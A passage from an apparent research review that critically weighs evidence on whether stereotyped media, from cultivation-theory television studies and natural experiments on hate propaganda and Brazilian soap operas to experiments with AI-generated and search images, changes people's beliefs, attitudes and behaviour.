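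The estimate for likable Black characters is in the opposite direction. Tukachinsky and colleagues suggest that white viewers may have seen such characters as exceptions. They cite earlier interviews in which white viewers of *The Cosby Show* welcomed its wealthy Black family into their homes but did not extend that welcome to Black people in general.

The more serious problem is the small number of surveys. Although there were thousands of respondents, everyone interviewed in the same year had the same television scores, so there were only six sets of scores. The model fits five adjustable numbers (a baseline and one for each of four television variables) to six yearly averages, so almost any set of variables would fit closely, whether or not television had any influence.

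The estimates for Latino characters also look implausible. Taken literally, they imply that one more highly sexualised Latino character on prime-time television would make white Americans 11 points colder towards Latinos. Different types of character tended to become more common at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

None of the surveys recorded what respondents watched, and much else changed in American race relations over those 20 years, from the Los Angeles riots of 1992 to Barack Obama's election. The content analysis is a valuable record of what television showed, but the evidence linking it to attitudes is only suggestive.

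### Whether light viewers are a fair comparison

Potter raised a different objection in 1993, quoted in McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis*. People who watch little television may still pick up its ideas from friends, or from institutions that television has influenced. If so, light viewers have also been exposed, and comparing them with heavy viewers understates television's total effect.

According to McGraw Hill, cultivation researchers reply that this is an argument about transmission, or how television's messages reach people. The reply is consistent with the theory, which is about a whole culture, but it makes the theory harder to test. If everyone absorbed television's messages equally, comparing heavy and light viewers would miss the effect, just as a single-clip experiment would. The theory could then be supported by a gap between the two groups but not refuted by the lack of one.

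Bobba and colleagues found that the link between the newspaper's tone and teenagers' beliefs held whether or not the teenagers read newspapers. They interpret this as the influence of a wider news environment, which also reaches people through television, social media and conversation. But an event that generates negative headlines can also change opinions directly, and their design can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the coverage.

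Natural experiments, in which something outside viewers' control determines who receives a channel and when, are less prone to self-selection bias. They can still understate an effect if it spreads by word of mouth to places without the channel.

### From television to feeds

Signorielli, Morgan and Shanahan (2015), in *Yesterday's New Cultivation, Tomorrow*, argue that cultivation theory still applies to newer media. The main quantitative evidence comes from Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, who pooled 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an overall correlation of 0.123 between social media use and various attitudes and beliefs, slightly higher than for television. The correlation was larger in younger samples and smaller when researchers measured active use.

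The correlation was also larger for exposure to specific types of content than for general use, the reverse of the pattern for television. Personalised feeds could explain this, since two people who each spend an hour on the same app may see nothing in common. But self-selection would also produce this pattern, because people have more control over which accounts they follow than over how many hours they have to be online for friends and work.

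Personalisation weakens a basic assumption of cultivation research, that heavy users of a medium see roughly the same patterns. Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, note that filter bubbles and AI-generated content have called into question the idea of a large uniform audience. The default output of AI generators might restore some of that uniformity. If thousands of unrelated accounts use the same few generators without specifying what the people in their clips should look like, viewers with quite different feeds could still see the same skew in who plays the doctor and who plays the nurse.

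To test whether years of exposure change beliefs and attitudes, researchers would need to combine viewing histories, like those TikTok users have donated, with repeated surveys of the same people. They should measure beliefs about frequency, such as the share of doctors who are women, separately from attitudes, because existing evidence suggests that beliefs would change first. With 80% power, they would need about 780 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 and about 3,100 to detect a correlation of 0.05, which could easily be what remains after adjusting for who chooses to watch what.

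## Have stereotyped media changed behaviour outside the laboratory?

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of media on people from people's choices about what to watch. A natural experiment can avoid this problem when an accident, such as a hill blocking a radio signal, determines who sees or hears something. Researchers then compare the places that received it with those that didn't, almost as if reception had been assigned at random. The comparison is fair only if the accident affects the outcome through the medium alone. If villages behind hills are also poorer, for example, a difference in violence may have nothing to do with radio.

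Many of these studies count what people did, such as attacks, club memberships and births, which short experiments rarely capture. But few historical accidents make good natural experiments, and the ones researchers study tend to involve extreme media or extreme events.

### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* portrays Black men as sexual predators and the Ku Klux Klan as the heroes who stop them. About 10 million Americans, a fifth of the white adult population, saw it within two years. The film needed special projectors and a live orchestra, so it toured the country as a roadshow and took nearly five years to reach 621 counties. Ang (2023), in a paper named after the film, used this slow spread to compare lynchings and race riots in each county before and after the first showing, allowing for what was happening in the rest of the state in the same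 week. Both became about four times as frequent in the month after the film arrived.

This result rests on very few events. Lynchings rose by 0.0011 per county per week, or three or four lynchings across 621 counties over five weeks. Only 15 of the counties had a lynching or a riot in the following year. By the usual test, neither increase is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots). Ang also reshuffled the screening dates 500 times among counties in the same state. Two of the reshuffles produced a bigger jump in lynchings than the real dates did, and 37 produced a bigger jump in riots. The jump in lynchings is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, though its size is very uncertain. In an earlier draft, which the Harvard Kennedy School publicised, Ang reported a fivefold increase in lynchings and riots combined.

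The evidence on the Klan draws on many more counties. The original Klan had dissolved in the nineteenth century. A preacher refounded it in 1915 and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in the newspaper. By 1930, 56% of the counties that had shown the film had had a chapter at some point, compared with 25% of the rest. Distributors favoured large, wealthy towns, however, and these might have differed anyway. Ang therefore used a different accident, which was whether a county already had a theatre in 1914. In essence, the calculation is:

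effect of the film = (gap in Klan chapters between counties with and without a theatre) / (gap in screenings between the same counties)

The actual model also adjusts for population, literacy, newspapers and past lynchings. By its estimate, showing the film raised a county's chance of having a chapter by 66 percentage points.

This result is only right if theatres were connected with the Klan only through the film, and Ang's checks on that are good. The governor of Kansas banned the film, and Kansas counties with theatres were no more likely than others to get a chapter. Theatres that opened after the roadshow didn't predict chapters either. Showings of *Mickey*, a comedy that sold far more tickets, also didn't predict chapters once Ang took account of where *The Birth of a Nation* had played.

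The estimate of 66 points is still hard to take literally, because it is more than double the raw gap of 31. Ang thinks the raw gap is too small, partly because some screenings left no record and partly because the film went to affluent places while the Klan recruited from the lower middle class. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Fryer and Levitt's finding in *Hatred and Profits*, based on membership records, that Klansmen were better educated than the typical American and more likely to have professional jobs. Ang's model also estimates an effect of 101 percentage points in counties with low church membership, which is impossible for a probability.

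Kaestner, in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023), rejects the whole analysis as "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The timing gives this argument some support. The Klan set up a recruitment department in June 1920, and Ang's data include only five chapters before the end of 1919 but 1,047 by 1925. The film may have influenced where recruiters succeeded more than whether the boom happened. It is also unclear how much the boom mattered, since Fryer and Levitt found few tangible social or political effects of the 1920s Klan and little evidence that it increased lynching.

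A further difficulty is that the film contained much more than stereotypes. It gave the new Klan its white robes and burning crosses, which the original Klan had not used in the way the film showed. It also promoted reunion among white Americans. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciliation Narratives* that its screenings led to more patriotic public language, more military enlistment and more cultural similarity between North and South. A natural experiment measures the combined effect of all these elements, so it cannot show what the demeaning portrayals would have done without the film's call to join a group or cause.

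Ang found no change in how counties voted. In surveys from the 1970s, places that had shown the film had more people with extremely negative views of Black Americans and fewer with mildly negative ones, while the share with positive views was nearly the same. This looks more like existing racists becoming more extreme than other people becoming racist, although decades of Klan activity could by then have caused the shift.

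### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the station's effect on the violence by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. Software predicted which parts of 1,065 villages could pick up the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitters, so that the remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether hills blocked the signal. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

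A village with one standard deviation more radio coverage had 12–13% more people prosecuted. This implies that RTLM caused about 51,000 people nationwide to take part, or 10% of all participants. The share was larger in the organised militias, at roughly 22,000 of 77,000. Most of those 22,000 came from spillovers, meaning that militia violence was higher when neighbouring villages had reception. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

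Critics doubt both the radio data and the conclusion. Yanagizawa-Drott used figures from a government agency that put a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. But Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, cites a radio technician who testified at the journalists' trial that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the software's coverage estimates are wrong for many villages.

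Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans listened to the radio in bars, at work and in taxis, and passed on what they heard. One militia member listened each morning on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people the news. This is a problem for the estimate, but it may not favour the sceptics. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the two kinds of village differed less in exposure than in reception, and the comparison would usually understate RTLM's influence.

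Danning also tested whether radio coverage helps to predict violence. Given two random villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. This is weak evidence against a modest effect, because a factor that accounts for 1% or 2% of the variation between villages can add thousands of killers across a country while barely improving predictions.

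Straus points out that the genocidal violence began early in some places that RTLM probably didn't reach. The international court that convicted the journalists listed only about ten cases in which the station named people or places that killers then attacked. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed said local people had recruited them face to face. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact". That is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%, particularly if a few listeners in each area did the recruiting.

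### Where prejudice already existed

Other natural experiments suggest that hostile media do most harm where many people are already hostile. According to Danning's review, Nazi radio propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism, but to fewer where antisemitism had been weak. Broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. In Croatia, villages that could receive Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. The stations were not trying to win over Croats, so this was probably a backlash against the broadcasts.

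Research on social media suggests the same. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied VKontakte, a Russian network that spread first among people who had studied at the same university as its founder. Cities that happened to have sent more students there around the time the founder attended therefore adopted the network earlier. According to Ang's summary, it increased hate crimes only in places that were already xenophobic.

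Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany in the mid-2010s. When anti-refugee posts surged on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used it, and this pattern largely disappeared during local internet outages and Facebook outages. The outages make the study persuasive, because an underlying rise in hatred would probably not pause when the connection failed. But outages are short and attacks are rare, so the estimates for those periods are based on few events. Müller and Schwarz also measured hostile posts in general, so their results don't show whether stereotyped images had more or less effect than arguments and rumours.

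### Small changes in news reports

Changes in newspapers' routine reporting are more like a generator that merely shows too many male engineers than any of the media discussed so far are. German newspapers often leave out a suspect's origin to avoid stigmatising minorities. In July 2016, the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a regional paper in eastern Germany, announced that it would always state the offender's origin, whether foreign or German. Keita, Renault and Valette (2022), in *The Usual Suspects*, combined 402,819 crime articles from 25 newspapers with a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2014 and 2018. They compared districts where the *Sächsische Zeitung* sold well with districts where it didn't.

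After the change, the newspaper disclosed offenders' origins about 8 percentage points more often than other newspapers, mainly because it identified more offenders as German. People in its area became less worried about immigration and less supportive of the anti-immigration party AfD. Keita and colleagues suggest that when an article gives no origin, many readers assume the offender is foreign. They found no change in the newspaper's tone or in how much it wrote about crime, so a modest shift in who appeared as a criminal seems to have been enough to change attitudes.

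The effect was small. The policy changed the minds of about 2.6% of the people it reached who could have changed, compared with an average persuasion rate of 10.2% in five studies of media and voting that Ang cites. The main weakness is that only one newspaper changed its rules, in one part of one state. Attitudes there had not been improving faster than elsewhere beforehand, but another local event in mid-2016 could have contributed to the effect. Concern about immigration is also an attitude, and only the study's measure of party support comes closer to behaviour.

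Keita and colleagues describe two similar cases. In 2013, the Associated Press stopped using the term "illegal immigrant", and readers of newspapers that relied heavily on its articles became less likely to support restrictive immigration policies (a persuasion rate of 1.9–4.4%). In Switzerland, newspapers covered crimes by foreigners disproportionately before the 2009 referendum on banning minarets. Researchers estimated that without this bias, the vote for the ban would have been 4.1 percentage points lower. The ban won about 57.5% of the vote, so it would probably have passed anyway, but 4 points could decide a closer referendum.

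### Portrayals that help

Brazilian soap operas, called novelas, offer the best evidence that a repeated portrayal can change behaviour even without an explicit argument. From the 1960s to the 1990s, most of the younger women in leading roles had no children, and most of the others had one. Globo, the network that made most novelas, reached different parts of Brazil in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared births in areas before and after Globo's signal arrived. Women with access to Globo were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

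La Ferrara and colleagues tested whether Globo had expanded first into places where birth rates were about to fall, and concluded that this did not explain their result. Another possible explanation is that television may affect behaviour simply by keeping people busy. Ang cites a study of American cinemas in which assaults fell on days when violent films drew large audiences, apparently because potential attackers were at the cinema.

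Babies' names suggest that the content of the novelas mattered too. In areas that received Globo's signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names included a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it, according to an early version of the study quoted in Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013). Parents clearly noticed the characters, although copying a name is much easier than changing family size. The Inter-American Development Bank, which published the early version, also lists education, contraception and government policy among the causes of Brazil's changing families.

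A field experiment can test media in real surroundings without waiting for a chance event. In research published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned communities in Rwanda to listen to one of two radio dramas for a year. One was about two feuding villages and carried messages about prejudice, violence and trauma, and the other was about health. Listeners to the first drama barely changed their personal beliefs, for instance about what causes violence, but they did change their sense of what people around them do and should do, such as marrying across group lines or speaking up when they disagree.

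Groups that had heard the reconciliation drama also behaved differently. When each community had to decide how to share a cassette player, these groups were more willing to discuss it openly instead of leaving it to a local official. Only about a dozen communities took part. People also listened together, so some of the effect may have come from talking about the programme afterwards. But people discuss and share online video too, and an experiment on isolated viewers would miss that.

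Paluck's result complicates the idea that exposure changes beliefs, then attitudes, then behaviour. A portrayal may change what people do by changing what they think others will accept, even if their own opinion of a group stays the same. Ang suggests that *The Birth of a Nation* may have had a similar effect, since packed screenings with cheering audiences could have shown racists how many others agreed with them.

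### What the harmful cases have in common

The film and RTLM both portrayed the target group as a threat and violence against it as self-defence. Both passed as truth. RTLM was a trusted news source, and Griffith reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who found a factual error in the film. Neither had much competition, because cinema was new and radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. In both cases, organised groups were also ready to turn the audience's hostility into action. Rwanda's militias operated even at village level, and its government had made clear that it would not punish killers and that Hutus who refused to take part were in danger themselves.

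This list comes from cases that researchers chose largely because violence followed, so it can't show that all these conditions are necessary. Testing that would require cases in which media was equally hostile but no violence followed, and few people study those. The evidence is better for existing prejudice, since several studies compared places with more and less of it and found different effects. A lack of competing media doesn't seem to be essential, since the German attacks on refugees took place in a country with plenty of other news, although competition may have kept the effect smaller.

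The table gives a rough judgement of how often each condition applies to three kinds of synthetic video.

| Condition | Default output | Fabricated news-like clips | Demeaning jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile story | Rarely | Often | Usually, as ridicule |
| Apparent truth | Only by implication | Yes, if viewers are fooled | Rarely |
| A threat that calls for action | Almost never | Sometimes | Rarely |
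| Little competing information | No | Briefly, or in closed groups | No |
| Organised group ready to act | Irrelevant | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Default output has almost nothing in common with the media linked to lynchings and genocide, so those cases are a poor guide to what a skewed set of doctors and nurses might do. The novelas and the *Sächsische Zeitung* are better comparisons, because both had an effect through who appeared in which role, without open hostility. But the novelas probably had advantages that default output lacks. Brazilians followed the same characters for months and liked them enough to name children after them, while a generated clip lasts a few seconds and its people are usually nameless. Viewers could also apply what they saw to their own families. If skewed clips have a comparable effect, they are more likely to change what viewers consider normal for people like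 themselves than how they treat others.

The harm that critics expect from default output would also be hard to detect with natural experiments. Researchers can count lynchings, prosecutions and births because someone recorded them, but there is no record of how often managers passed over a woman because they pictured an engineer as a man. The lack of natural experiments showing that mild stereotypes cause discrimination is therefore little evidence for or against such an effect.

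Fabricated news-like clips are the closest match. In 2018, villagers in India lynched five men after claims about child-kidnapping gangs spread on WhatsApp. One video that circulated during that year's panic was a Pakistani child-safety film, cut so that its staged kidnapping looked real. It showed an urgent threat and spread through private groups where few people would correct it. This evidence is anecdotal, and the mobs might have formed without the video. A generator can now produce such a scene in minutes, with a perpetrator from whichever group the user chooses. The food-benefits clips of 2025 shared some of the video's features, but they mainly invited contempt for the women they showed, and no organised group was waiting to attack those women.

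The danger from such a clip therefore depends heavily on where and when it appears. A fake clip of a minority member committing a robbery is probably much more dangerous during a riot in a town with active extremist groups than in an ordinary week elsewhere. The studies of existing prejudice support this, so the average effect across all viewers could be close to zero even while a few places suffer serious harm.

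Demeaning jokes are a poor match for RTLM because they usually lack the claim to truth and the threat. But if media work partly by showing people what others will tolerate, a racist cartoon with a million likes could embolden people who already hold racist views without changing those views. Platforms could test this by randomly showing users the same borderline clips with or without like counts, then comparing how often each group posts abuse in the following days.

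## What have experiments with AI-generated and search images found?

Researchers have tested images from AI generators and search engines by varying who appears in a set of pictures, showing the set to volunteers, and measuring what the volunteers then believe. These experiments used still images or text, so their results apply to video only if people respond to moving pictures in much the same way.

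### Estimates of who does a job

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments with images from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. In one, Americans looked at six generated faces of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some participants saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. They noted each face's age, apparent gender and apparent race, then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the US. The other experiments asked what share of a profession is white, what share of Middle Eastern men have beards, and what share of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

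The stereotyped sets raised estimates on every question except the share of a profession that is white. More varied sets, from modified versions of the generator, lowered estimates on all four questions. It made no significant difference whether participants believed that an AI or an artist had made the images, but the researchers planned their samples to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

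The procedure probably made the images more influential than they would be in a feed. Someone who has just recorded "male" six times has an obvious number in mind when next asked for a percentage of men. Participants could also easily guess what the experiment was about.

A lower estimate is not always more accurate, although AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as less biased. In the race experiment, one of the six people in the varied set was white, whereas about 62% of Americans are white. Anyone who took those six faces as a fair sample of chefs would make a less accurate estimate.

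In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked participants to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. On each of 100 trials, participants chose from photographs of a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). They then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of the generated images. Participants then repeated the task.

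The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28% to 27%. The generated images therefore raised the share by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group, with a 95% interval of 1 to 13. A follow-up with slight changes to the task gave similar results. The exposure was more realistic than in the previous experiment, since people look at an image on a phone for about 1.7 seconds on average. But participants knew that the images showed an AI's idea of a financial manager, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

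### Searching for pictures of a job

People usually see images because they searched for them or because a platform chose them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, studied image searches in a preregistered experiment with 423 Americans. One group used Google Images to find and upload pictures of 22 occupations. Another used Google News to find written descriptions of those occupations, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

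The image group's ratings were more strongly gendered than the other two groups' ratings, by 0.06 on average. If the scale represented shares of workers, that would be like moving from 70% men to 73%. The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the written descriptions by 0.42, about seven times the difference in ratings.

This measure does not record the direction of the association, so a participant who found a picture of a female engineer and then associated engineering with women would also count as having a stronger gender association. The result therefore shows that pictures made people think of jobs as more gendered, but not necessarily that pictures made them believe the stereotype.

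Guilbeault and colleagues also report that, across occupations, the gender in the uploads correlated closely with the gender in the ratings (r = 0.79). This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the uploads and ratings would correlate even if nobody learned anything from the pictures. For example, most pictures of nurses show women, and people already think of nurses as women. The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

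In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), three of the same researchers, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, found that online images show women as younger than men in the same roles, although the American workforce has no such gap. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

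### Hiring a wig maker

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested how images affect people's views of jobs they know little about. Most people already have a view of who becomes a nurse or an engineer, so the study used four occupations that few Americans know: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, then saw a page of image search results for it. The researchers had arranged the page to show either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women.

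Before seeing the pages, the 130 participants tended to assume the workers were men. The male-heavy pages did not significantly change this. After the balanced pages, 58% of answers named a woman, compared with 31% after the male-heavy pages. In a second experiment, the male-heavy pages did shift answers towards men, but pages with 70% women shifted answers towards women by about three times as much.

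Participants in the first experiment also chose between a male and a female job applicant based on their photographs. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39% of the time after seeing a male-heavy page and 64% of the time after seeing a balanced one. A later experiment that compared male-heavy pages with majority-female ones also found a large difference in hiring choices.

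A gap of 25 percentage points would be enormous in a real labour market, but the task was set up to produce a large effect. The applicants had no qualifications or experience to compare, so the search page was almost the only information available. Each participant also saw both male-heavy and balanced pages, and the contrast may have drawn attention to gender. Nobody made a hiring choice before seeing a page, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from male-heavy pages lowering women's chances and how much from balanced pages raising them.

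### Automatic associations

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) found much less. In three studies with 1,881 Americans in total, participants believed they were testing a new image generator. They chose prompts from a menu, such as "physicist" and "nurse", and saw four Stable Diffusion images for each. To avoid drawing attention to gender, they were asked only how many of the four looked like real photographs. Afterwards they took an IAT that measured how readily they paired men, rather than women, with brilliance.

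In the first study, some participants saw only stereotyped images of 12 occupations, so every physicist was a man and every nurse a woman. Their IAT scores were no higher than those of participants who saw only objects such as books and DVDs. The difference was d = 0.05 toward less bias, with a 95% interval from 0.27 less to 0.16 more. A milder version, in which three of every four people shown fitted the stereotype, didn't raise scores either.

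Counter-stereotypic images of female physicists and male nurses lowered scores in the first study (d = 0.29 compared with the object images). In the second study, the reduction was smaller and not significant (d = 0.13), although the difference from people who had seen no images was barely significant (p = 0.049). In the third, scores were slightly higher than after the object images (d = 0.08).

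Sim and colleagues suggest that the third study may have failed because they ran it in February 2025, when American news was full of arguments about diversity programmes. A simpler possibility is that the true effect is small. Weighted by sample size, the three comparisons with object images average a reduction of about d = 0.11 (interval −0.01 to 0.23).

The subgroup results are no more consistent. In the first study, the effect of the images depended on how often participants used image generators but not on their age, and in the second it depended on age but not on frequency of use. Real differences between groups would probably have appeared in both.

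The image search experiment gave a different result on the IAT. Guilbeault and colleagues tested how readily people paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, or roughly d = 0.3 if scores varied as much as in the studies by Sim and colleagues. Three days later, the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group, but the text group did not.

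This three-day difference is the best evidence that the effect of such images can outlast the session, but it is fragile. Even immediately after the searches, the image and text groups did not clearly differ (p = 0.09). The researchers call their IAT results "suggestive" because these scores were less stable across their studies than the ratings. The three-day result also concerns IAT scores, not ratings of occupations, so it doesn't show that a changed belief about who does a job lasts three days.

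If both IAT results are right, the tasks may explain the difference. People who search for pictures of 22 occupations and choose one for each spend much longer thinking about who does the job than people who judge whether images look real. Many of the 22 occupations were also in science or the arts, the two fields in that study's IAT, while male physicists and female nurses are less directly connected with brilliance.

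### Why stereotyped images may add so little

Balanced or counter-stereotypic images often had clearer effects than stereotyped ones. One explanation is that stereotyped images tell people what they already believe. In an invented example, someone thinks that 85% of engineers are men, and holds this view about as firmly as if they had met 20 engineers, 17 of them men. They then see six images and count the people in them as if they were six more engineers:

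new estimate = (17 + men in the images) / (20 + 6)

Another person has hardly any idea who becomes a peruker, and starts from the equivalent of one man and one woman.

| Starting estimate | After six men | After three men and three women | After six women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers: 85% men | 88% | 77% | 65% |
| Perukers: 50% men | 88% | 50% | 13% |

Images of six male engineers raise the first estimate by only 3 points, while images of six female engineers lower it by 20. The same images of men raise the second estimate by 38 points. Generated people are not a sample of real workers, but participants in the study by AlDahoul and colleagues gave much the same answers regardless of who they believed had made the images.

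This would explain why stereotyped images of physicists and nurses had little effect in the studies by Sim and colleagues, who propose a similar reason. It also fits the higher estimates for beards and head coverings, if most of the American participants knew few people from the Middle East. By this reasoning, skewed default output would mislead viewers most about unfamiliar jobs and groups, and audits of images of doctors and nurses would miss much of the problem.

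The example also implies that each additional image changes the estimate less. The first six male perukers change it far more than the next six would. But an estimate can stay wrong if all of a person's information comes from the same skewed source.

### AI advice in words

Text can influence how people judge an individual. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose two traits from a list of six that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people link each trait with men or women. Without help, participants tended to choose "male" traits for men and "female" traits for women.

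For a second batch of faces, the screen highlighted two traits that an AI had supposedly recommended. Stereotyped recommendations made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and counter-stereotypic ones reversed their bias. A replication with 191 people had the same result. In two more experiments, the advice consisted of character descriptions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and the results were similar.

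Allan and colleagues argue that stereotyped advice spreads more easily. In the replication, participants' final bias was 46% as large as the bias in the stereotyped recommendations, but only 29% as large as the bias in the counter-stereotypic ones. However, participants started out biased towards the stereotype, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If both kinds of advice had an effect of 37.5%, a starting bias of 8.5% would produce exactly these results.

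A separate measure gives some evidence that people resist counter-stereotypic advice, but only about men. Participants accepted recommendations about women equally often whether or not these followed the stereotype, but they were less willing to accept "female" traits for men.

The highlighted traits stayed on the screen until participants answered, so the first two experiments may have measured willingness to follow advice rather than a change of opinion. That willingness still matters when someone uses an AI tool to assess job applicants, but it is less relevant when someone watches a stereotyped clip and meets a member of the group days later.

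### Do estimates change while attitudes stay the same?

Together, the image experiments might suggest that stereotyped images change people's estimates of how common something is but not their attitudes. The table lists the measures in order, from the closest to what the images showed to the most distant.

| Study | Measure | After stereotyped images | After balanced or counter-stereotypic images |
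|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Share of a group or profession | Higher on three of four questions | Lower on all four |
| Glickman and Sharot | Most likely financial manager | White men chosen more often | Not tested |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Likely gender in an unfamiliar job | No clear change in the first experiment, more male in the second | More female |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Gender associated with a job | More strongly gendered | Not tested |
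| Guilbeault and colleagues | Science and arts IAT | More bias | Not tested |
| Sim and colleagues | Brilliance IAT | No clear change | Less bias in one of three studies |
| Sim and colleagues | Stated beliefs about gender and brilliance | No clear change | No clear change |

Several teams using different images and questions found that estimates can change, so the evidence for this is fairly good. There is much weaker evidence that attitudes stay the same, because these experiments hardly measured them. Pairing men with brilliance links a group to a trait, but it doesn't show whether someone dislikes women, distrusts them or would rather not work with them.

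Even the stated beliefs that did not change were partly about frequency. One item asked whether a man is more likely than a woman to have a genius-level IQ. The images showed who works as a physicist, so participants would have had to draw their own conclusions about IQ. Sim and colleagues did not test whether the images changed estimates of the share of physicists who are men. If those estimates had risen while beliefs about genius stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the effect stops at the first step, a change in estimated frequency.

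In these experiments, images seem to mainly change beliefs about the exact thing they show. Wang and colleagues found little pragmatic harm from errors in image search, which is broadly consistent with this pattern. The hiring experiments are a partial exception, although the only information they gave about the job was who appeared to do it.

Sim and colleagues included a sexism questionnaire as an exploratory measure. Men scored higher on "benevolent" sexism, meaning seemingly kind but patronising views of women, after seeing balanced images (p = 0.042 for the interaction). With so many measures and comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance.

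A proper test of the idea would need to show everyone the same kinds of images in one experiment, then ask about frequency, feelings and behaviour. The order of the questions should vary, because estimating that 90% of engineers are men may change how someone answers the next question.

### The effect of asking straight away

Nearly all these experiments measured outcomes within minutes of exposure, which could inflate effects on numerical estimates in particular. Because of anchoring, people's next numerical answer tends to shift towards a number they have just seen, or could easily work out from six pictures, even if they have learned nothing.

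But the results more likely differ because of differences in the studies' questions and in how much attention participants paid to gender. Immediate testing alone can't explain the difference, because Sim and colleagues also tested people straight after they saw the images, when any effect should have been strongest, and stereotyped output still did not increase bias.

Waiting a week before asking for estimates would help separate learning from anchoring. If people who saw six male accountants still gave higher estimates, they would probably have learned something from the images. Asking about a related job would also help, because someone whose picture of the profession had changed might give a higher estimate for auditors too, while someone who only remembered the six faces would have little reason to.

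Glickman and Sharot call for research on how long the effects last, but argue that even a temporary effect could matter because so many people use AI. Their argument is reasonable for decisions that people make soon after seeing an image, for example when a manager generates a picture of "a good candidate" for a presentation and then reads applications. It is weaker for casual viewing, because hours or days usually pass before the viewer makes a relevant decision.

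### Is video more powerful than text?

*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on foreign policy opinions, tested whether realistic AI-generated video persuades people more than text does. Participants received a scenario as a video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, or a short text of the kind researchers normally use.

The video's effects on emotional responses and policy preferences were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions had more effect than the short one on every measure except attentiveness, which suggests that the amount of detail mattered more than the medium.

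The experiment did not test stereotypes. Its scenario about another country gave viewers an argument to consider, whereas a stereotyped clip may work by repeatedly showing a type of person without arguing for anything. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that video multiplies the effects found with still images.

A video of a doctor giving a test almost always shows someone who looks like a man or a woman, while a sentence about the same scene need not mention the doctor's gender. This difference probably explains much of the gap between pictures and text in the image search experiment, where the written descriptions often left gender out.

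Guilbeault and colleagues think pictures also have an effect of their own. Participants who uploaded gendered pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings (0.41) than those who uploaded gendered descriptions of the same jobs (0.35). But this comparison was not randomized, because participants chose what to upload. Someone who already thinks of a job as male may be more likely to pick a picture of a man. Participants also had different results to choose from in Google Images and Google News.

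### Repeated exposure

None of these experiments showed people stereotyped video, and none repeated the exposure on later days.

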